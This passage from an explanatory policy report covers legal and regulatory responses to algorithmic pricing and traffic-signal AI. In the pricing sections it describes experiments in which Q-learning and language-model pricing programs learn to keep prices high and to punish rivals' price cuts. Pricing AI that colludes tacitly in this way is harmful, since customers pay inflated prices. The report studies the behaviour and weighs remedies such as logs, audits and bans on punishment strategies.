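|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage judgment | Use of other owners' private data; pressure to accept recommendations | Nothing | The monitor and the Justice Department |
| Willow Bridge terms (proposed) | Pooling data across owners; using competitors' private data | Nothing | The Justice Department |
| California's AB 325 | Common pricing algorithms used in a conspiracy or with coercion | Nothing | Nobody routinely; possibly the parties to a lawsuit |
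| New York's rent-software law | Setting rents on the advice of software that pools landlords' data | Nothing | Nobody routinely; possibly the parties to a lawsuit |
| New York's disclosure law | Personalised pricing without a notice | That an algorithm used their data | Nobody routinely |

None of these measures would stop two independent Q-learning programs from keeping prices high. California's act and New York's rent law both target software that several companies share or that pools their data. The RealPage and Willow Bridge terms bind only those two companies.

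### Cases and powers in Europe

European authorities have had the most success when people used software to carry out an ordinary agreement. In 2016 Britain's CMA fined Trod, which had agreed with a competitor not to undercut it on posters sold through Amazon. The two sellers used repricing software to keep to the deal, but the illegal act was the agreement between people.

In 2018 the European Commission fined four electronics makers a total of about €111 million for pressuring online retailers to keep prices up. Many retailers used programs that automatically matched competitors' prices, so when a maker got one low-priced retailer to charge more, others followed. Customers of those retailers could pay more even if the retailers didn't know about the arrangement. The FTC alleges the same about shops that matched Amazon's prices.

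In March 2026 the CMA opened an investigation involving hotels. An investigation isn't a finding that anyone broke the law.

Britain and Germany also have powers that don't depend on proving an agreement. The CMA can investigate a whole market and order changes if it finds that one of the market's features harms competition. Germany's competition authority has had a similar power since 2023, which it can use if it finds a serious and lasting disturbance of competition after a sector inquiry. These powers suit learned collusion better than price-fixing law does, because an authority could change the conditions that keep prices high without proving that any seller had done wrong. It would still need good evidence that competition had failed, and sellers that had broken no rule could reasonably object to new restrictions.

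Since 2013, Germany has required petrol stations to report price changes to a public database. Drivers can compare these prices through apps, but stations can also use the data to respond to a rival's price cut before many drivers have noticed it.

Limits on price changes are meant to shift that balance back towards drivers. Since 2011, Austrian fuel stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can cut them at any time. Under this rule, a resetting tool can't raise prices several times a day, and a station can't quickly reverse a mistaken price cut. But the rule doesn't prevent stations from instantly matching each other's price cuts, as seen at German stations. Stations might also charge more at noon because they have to wait a day for another chance to raise prices.

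### Presuming an agreement

A bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in the US Congress in 2024, and again in 2025, would keep the requirement of an agreement but make an agreement easier to prove. Courts would presume one when competitors share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm, and enforcers could demand details of how an algorithm works. The companies would then have to explain themselves, which makes sense because they hold the evidence.

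The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests the main objection to this bill. If companies risk a lawsuit by choosing their competitors' supplier, some will settle for worse software or none, and their customers will lose any savings from the better product. The objection is weaker against this bill than against a ban on all shared software, since a supplier could avoid the presumption by keeping each client's data separate. But like existing law, the bill would not address programs that learn separately from public prices.

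### Banning what an algorithm does

Joseph Harrington has proposed banning pricing algorithms that have certain properties, whatever their owners intended. He would focus on properties that reward competitors for high prices and punish them for cuts. To identify what to ban, researchers would let programs learn in simulated markets, then look for properties that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. An authority could check for a banned property by reading the code or by feeding a program prices and recording its responses.

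The duopoly shows why the property needs a careful definition. After a forced price cut to 1.66, the Q-learning programs that had settled at 1.78 responded with a price of about 1.54. A seller that cared only about the current round would charge about 1.55, so the first response can't distinguish punishment from ordinary competition. An investigator would have to watch the following rounds, in which colluding programs climb back towards 1.78 while short-sighted competitors continue down towards 1.47.

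A ban on punishment would also not cover the two UCB programs, whose prices stayed high because they explored badly. If the ban defined punishment too broadly, sellers might stop responding to competitors' price cuts at all, which would protect the expensive seller from competition. A more drastic rule would stop programs from using competitors' prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, hiding those prices from language models lowered average prices, but unevenly. In a real market, such a rule would also prevent a shop from noticing that a competitor had become cheaper.

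Some economists doubt that better algorithms help firms collude. The Third Circuit cites work by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts make each firm more tempted to undercut its rivals when customers are willing to pay a lot. A rule that discouraged such forecasts could therefore make collusion easier. However, their argument concerns forecasting, and a program can also learn from how competitors respond.

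### Logs, tests and a specialist regulator

Requiring sellers to keep logs is less intrusive. A useful log would record each price, the data behind it, the cost the seller had entered, the version of the program and any human override. An auditor could then estimate regret and replay decisions. Keeping logs would cost little for a company whose software already stores most of this data, but it would burden a market trader with a simple repricing tool, so a regulator might exempt small sellers. The requirement would still have to cover every major seller in a market, because an auditor can't tell from one seller's log whether another seller's program would have retaliated against a price cut.

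Testing pricing algorithms before release would catch some problems before they affected customers. The lawyer Andrew Tutt has suggested a federal agency that would approve high-risk algorithms in advance, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Under the Willow Bridge terms, suppliers already certify what data their product uses, but not what prices it produces.

Certifying prices would be much harder, because a program's prices can depend on which rival it faces. A certificate based on a test against one rival could mislead buyers in a market with another. A seller can also change the prompt or the format of the sales data after the test, and a program that keeps learning can change without the seller's involvement. Requiring new approval after every change would delay useful updates, including ones that lower prices. A regulator could instead test the combinations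 of programs that large sellers use, and repeat the tests after major changes.

A specialist regulator could require records from all the sellers in a market and hire people who know how to run joint simulations. It could also see patterns that span several suppliers, which a monitor at one company cannot. Opponents can fairly say that it would duplicate the work of existing competition authorities and take up companies' time before anyone has measured how common learned collusion is. Giving the existing authorities the same staff and the power to demand logs might provide much of the benefit. They could begin with a confidential register of which large sellers use which pricing software.

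## What oversight applies to automated traffic control?

Competition law offers no remedy for long waits at traffic signals, because signals are supposed to coordinate. The rules that apply to signals are mostly meant to prevent crashes and breakdowns. A signal that works as designed can make pedestrians wait three times as long as drivers without violating the European Union's AI law or the American manual on signals.

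### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of the act's Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic as high-risk. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, this is because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and economic life.

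The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a traffic control system as high-risk only if it directly protects the road network from physical harm, which excludes software that merely informs people or improves efficiency. The user must also be a road authority or transport-systems operator that its country has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate directive.

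In the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* web page, AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but a platform that analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes is not. The table extends this reasoning to European versions of the systems in earlier sections, though only the first two rows follow closely from the Commission's examples.

| System | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
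|---|---|---|
| Adaptive signals, such as Surtrac | Yes, if the operator is a critical entity | They change the lights directly |
| Timing advice that engineers apply, such as Green Light | Probably not | An engineer makes the change |
| Learned speed limits, as on Interstate 24 | Probably, on the same condition | They warn drivers about queues |
| Navigation apps | Probably not | They suggest routes and don't directly protect the road |
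| Variable tolls | Probably not | They manage demand |

Older signals may fall outside the act, which covers only software that infers its outputs from its inputs. Its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules people wrote. A fixed timetable therefore does not count as AI under the act, and the max pressure rule may not either, although drivers can find its red lights just as puzzling as those set by AI.

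The Commission's treatment of adaptive signals is open to challenge. Most of these signals adjust the lights to reduce delay, which sounds like the kind of optimisation the draft excludes. Signal controllers also normally have a separate safety check that stops conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green light together, and the draft asks assessors to consider such backups. A city could argue that the AI only saves time because the separate check protects people. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy.

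Residents may not be able to find out whether the act covers their city's traffic signals. Under the draft, a critical entity can ask its suppliers to comply without revealing that it has been designated.

### Missing rights and remaining duties

Even high-risk traffic systems are exempt from three provisions that would help affected people. The amended articles appear in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new text:

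- **Explanation.** Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, but not if the decision came from a point 2 system.
- **Rights assessment.** Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, except for point 2 systems.
- **Registration.** Under Article 49, most high-risk systems go into an EU database, but point 2 systems are registered only at national level. The article does not require countries to make those registers public.

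Losing the right to an explanation probably matters least, since a 40-second wait would rarely count as a significant effect. The rights assessment would have been more useful because it would have required a city to list the groups its signals were likely to affect and the specific risks to each. That could have alerted officials to pedestrians' waits before the system went live.

The remaining duties are mainly about safety and record-keeping. Suppliers must manage risks, test the system, document how it works, build in automatic logs and design it so that a person can override or stop it. They assess their own compliance, without an outside body. The operator must monitor the system, assign trained staff to oversee it, report serious incidents and keep the logs for at least six months. National authorities can fine companies that breach these duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or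 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

Human oversight can mean watching for unusual behaviour and intervening, rather than approving every change. That is all staff could realistically do with a system as busy as Interstate 24's signs. If a supplier describes in advance how a system will change as it learns, those changes don't require a new assessment. A signal could therefore treat a side street differently after a year of learning without anyone reassessing the signal.

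Article 26 also requires operators to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions "related to natural persons", with no exemption for traffic. It is unclear whether a green light for a whole street counts as such a decision. If it does, a notice at the junction might satisfy the duty, but it would not explain why anyone had to wait. Anyone can complain to the national authority about a breach of the act, but a long wait is not in itself a breach.

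The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, which now apply to new traffic systems from 2 December 2027. A city that switches on a system in March 2027 and leaves its design unchanged has until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private operator's existing system has to comply only if its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, so companies should not count on another delay.

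### Who answers for a red light in the United States?

In the United States, the city, county or state agency that runs a traffic signal is responsible for its timing. Federal regulations make the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD) the national standard for signs, signals and road markings. Its 11th edition came out in December 2023, and states had two years from January 2024 to adopt it.

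The manual gives engineers figures for many safety-related timings. For example, it recommends 3 to 6 seconds of yellow, and a walk signal of at least 7 seconds followed by enough time to cross at 3.5 feet per second. For a 45-foot crosswalk, that is 7 + 45/3.5, or about 20 seconds, the same minimum that Boston uses. But the manual sets no general limit on how long a pedestrian can wait for the walk signal, and it largely lets engineers decide how to divide green time between streets.

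States license professional engineers and can discipline them for work that endangers the public. This gives an engineer a strong personal reason to reject a dangerous timing plan, but not to object to a safe one that makes drivers on a side street wait. Responsibility is also harder to assign when a program learns its own timing, because an engineer may have approved the reward and the safety limits without seeing the sequence of green lights that delayed a particular driver.

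Oregon has even used licensing rules against an outsider. The state's engineering board fined Mats Järlström $500 for practising engineering without a licence after he sent officials his criticism of the formula for timing yellow lights. He sued, and a federal court ruled in his favour in 2018.

Federal rules on AI don't cover most traffic signals. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) introduced a single category of "high-impact AI" that needs closer checks. The category includes AI that is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on public safety or critical infrastructure, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. A traffic signal could plausibly meet that definition, but the underlying memo, M-25-21, applies to federal departments and agencies, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal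 Agencies* explains, and they run very few signals.

Those agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year and report any waivers they grant from the safeguards, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The lists don't include city traffic signals. The memo's definition of AI also excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as map navigation.

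### What a register entry tells a resident

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. The Dutch national Algorithm Register has an entry for Amsterdam's smart traffic lights, *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)*. The summary says the lights can recognise traffic, which makes it possible to "prioritise certain traffic flows over others", but it doesn't say which flows. It describes the algorithm's impact as low, but the field for an impact assessment is blank.

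Other Dutch authorities classify similar signals differently. Groningen's entry in the Algorithm Register and another authority's are both titled *Intelligent Traffic Control Installation (iVRI) at traffic lights*. A fourth entry, *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI) and/or -VRI-ready*, has almost the same summary as Amsterdam's.

| Entry | Category | Impact assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
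| Amsterdam | Other algorithms | Blank | Out of use |
| Groningen | Impactful algorithms | Blank | In use |
| Second authority with Groningen's title | High-risk AI system | Data protection assessment | In use |
| Entry with a summary like Amsterdam's | Impactful algorithms | Blank | In use |

Differences between the systems may justify some of these labels. But a resident can't learn much from the category alone, because the fourth entry describes its algorithm as "low impact" while listing it among "impactful algorithms".

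*Algoritme intelligente verkeersregel installatie*, from the province of South Holland, gives more detail about data. The province's signals use detectors in the road, push buttons, and data from phones and on-board computers. The province acknowledges that the phone and vehicle data could identify people, and says that everyone who processes the data has signed an agreement. It describes monitoring traffic flow and whether the lights work properly, which would not necessarily show how long pedestrians wait to cross.

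These data have caused a dispute over privacy. In Privacy-Web's *Rijkswaterstaat plaatst tientallen volgverkeerslichten*, the Dutch infrastructure ministry says that a signal gives each approaching vehicle a random code that expires once it has passed, and that the next signal assigns a new one. The ministry acknowledges that combining smart signals with cameras and road sensors could conflict with privacy law, and the data protection authority had warned against signals that track people. A city that wants to measure waits more accurately therefore has to decide how much to record about individual trips.

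Residents may learn more about goals from funding documents. CROW's *Voorbeelden van beleidsmatige inzet van iVRI's* describes a Dutch subsidy for 419 new smart signals run by 28 public authorities. Each application had to give policy reasons for the signals, and most of the authorities use them to support walking and cycling. This is good evidence that funders can make cities state their goals, but it doesn't show that pedestrians now wait less. The US government could attach a similar condition to its road grants, which would cover many cities that the AI memo doesn't.

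Helsinki and Amsterdam launched registers at the same time in 2020, and Helsinki's early entries included chatbots and library services. In the United Kingdom, central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Councils, which run many of the country's traffic signals, may publish such records but are not required to.

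### Publishing the weights

A register entry could be much more useful if it stated whose delay the system counts and how much weight each group gets. Suppose a city judges a timing plan by the total

$$D = \sum_g w_g\, n_g\, d_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of people in group $g$, $d_g$ is their average wait and $w_g$ is the weight the city gives to their time. In the invented example from the section on auditing, extra green time for a main road saved 1,000 drivers 3 seconds each. It cost 100 drivers on the side street 15 seconds each and 200 pedestrians 10 seconds each.

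If all drivers have a weight of 1 and pedestrians a weight of $w$, the change in the total is −3,000 + 1,500 + 2,000$w$. The new plan is an improvement only if $w$ is below 0.75, meaning the city values a minute of a pedestrian's time at less than 45 seconds of a driver's. People can argue about that number without knowing anything about the software, and a resident who thinks everyone's time should count equally has a clear reason to oppose the plan.

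Many signal systems have no explicit weights, so a city would first have to work out which weights its signal timing plans imply. Publishing a weight doesn't guarantee that the controller acts on it. A high weight for pedestrians would have made no difference in Surtrac, because its cameras pointed only at vehicles. A city should therefore also list the groups its sensors can't detect.

### Reporting waits and consulting residents

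Cities could check the effect of their weights by reporting actual waits for drivers, bus passengers, cyclists and pedestrians, broken down by neighbourhood. Many controllers already log the necessary events (see the section on auditing), but cities would often need extra counts of pedestrians and cyclists. A small city could start with its busiest junctions and those that attract the most complaints.

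Reporting average waits is not enough, because an average can hide very long ones. If nine pedestrians wait 35 seconds and one waits 185 seconds, the average is 50 seconds, the same as if all ten had waited 50. Reporting the share of people who wait more than, say, 90 seconds would show the difference. A city could lower that share by shortening signal cycles, but this would delay drivers somewhat, so it should report everyone's waits together.

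A city could consult the public every few years on a short list of goals, such as the maximum wait at a crossing, how much priority buses get, and how much extra delay on side streets is acceptable. Engineers would then adjust individual signals within those limits, since asking the public about every change in timing would be impractical. Consultations tend to attract people with time and strong opinions, and commuters from outside the city may have no say even though they wait at its lights. Surveying people at the junctions would help with both problems.

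There seems to be little evidence on whether publishing weights or waiting times changes how cities time their signals. A trial could compare junctions where a city publishes these figures with similar junctions where it collects them but doesn't publish them.

### Vendors' logs, security and trade secrets

A city can publish these figures only if it can get the data. The AI Act requires operators to keep logs for six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so a city may have nothing to keep if the supplier stores the logs on its own servers. Evaluators of Interstate 24 had a similar problem with data that contractors held.

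Cities could fix this in the contract by requiring the supplier to hand over logs in a standard format, record which software version was running, and allow independent researchers to use the data. Six months is also too short for many purposes. Evaluating a change in crashes usually takes years of data, and even a study of waiting times should compare the same season in two different years.

Storage would cost very little. If each of the 193,000 daily decisions on Interstate 24 took 100 bytes to record, a year's records would take up about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Staff time would cost more, since someone has to check the data, remove personal information and answer questions. Suppliers may also charge more for contracts with these terms, especially to small cities with little bargaining power.

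Security is a reasonable concern, because an attacker who controls the signals could block traffic or delay an ambulance. But keeping the timing rules secret gives only limited protection. In 2014, University of Michigan researchers tested a road agency's signals with its cooperation and found they could take control of the lights through unencrypted radio links and default passwords. Fixing those weaknesses matters more than hiding the timing rules. Cities can publish weights and monthly waits without giving an attacker much help, while keeping network details and live access confidential.

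Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to most of these proposals. How long people wait at public junctions and how much weight a city gives to their time are not the supplier's inventions. If a dispute depends on the code itself, an auditor could examine it confidentially.

### Duties for navigation companies

Neither the EU's draft guidelines nor the American AI memo is likely to give towns much influence over navigation apps. One proposal is to make the companies share aggregate data, such as how many trips their apps send down each street every hour and how many of those trips start or end nearby. Waze already shares reports of jams and accidents with public bodies that join its partner programme, but a town can't work out from those reports how much through traffic the app has sent it.

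Such counts would have given Leonia much better evidence, although they wouldn't show how many drivers would have taken the same streets without an app. On a quiet street, even an hourly count could reveal an individual's movements, so companies should withhold small numbers. Companies may worry that competitors could use the data to estimate the size of their customer base. A public body could collect the data in confidence and publish only the combined total for all apps.

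A stronger rule would require apps to avoid streets that a public authority has flagged as unsuitable for through traffic, for example in France's national database. The experience of Los Altos Hills and Leonia gives some reason to think such a rule can work, although the towns' signs may have deterred drivers regardless of what their apps recommended.

The rule would have to apply to every major app, because drivers could otherwise switch to one that still offered the shortcut. A regional authority could approve the list of streets after checking that no town was just sending its traffic to the next. It would also need to allow exceptions, such as when an accident blocks the main road and the side streets are the only way around.
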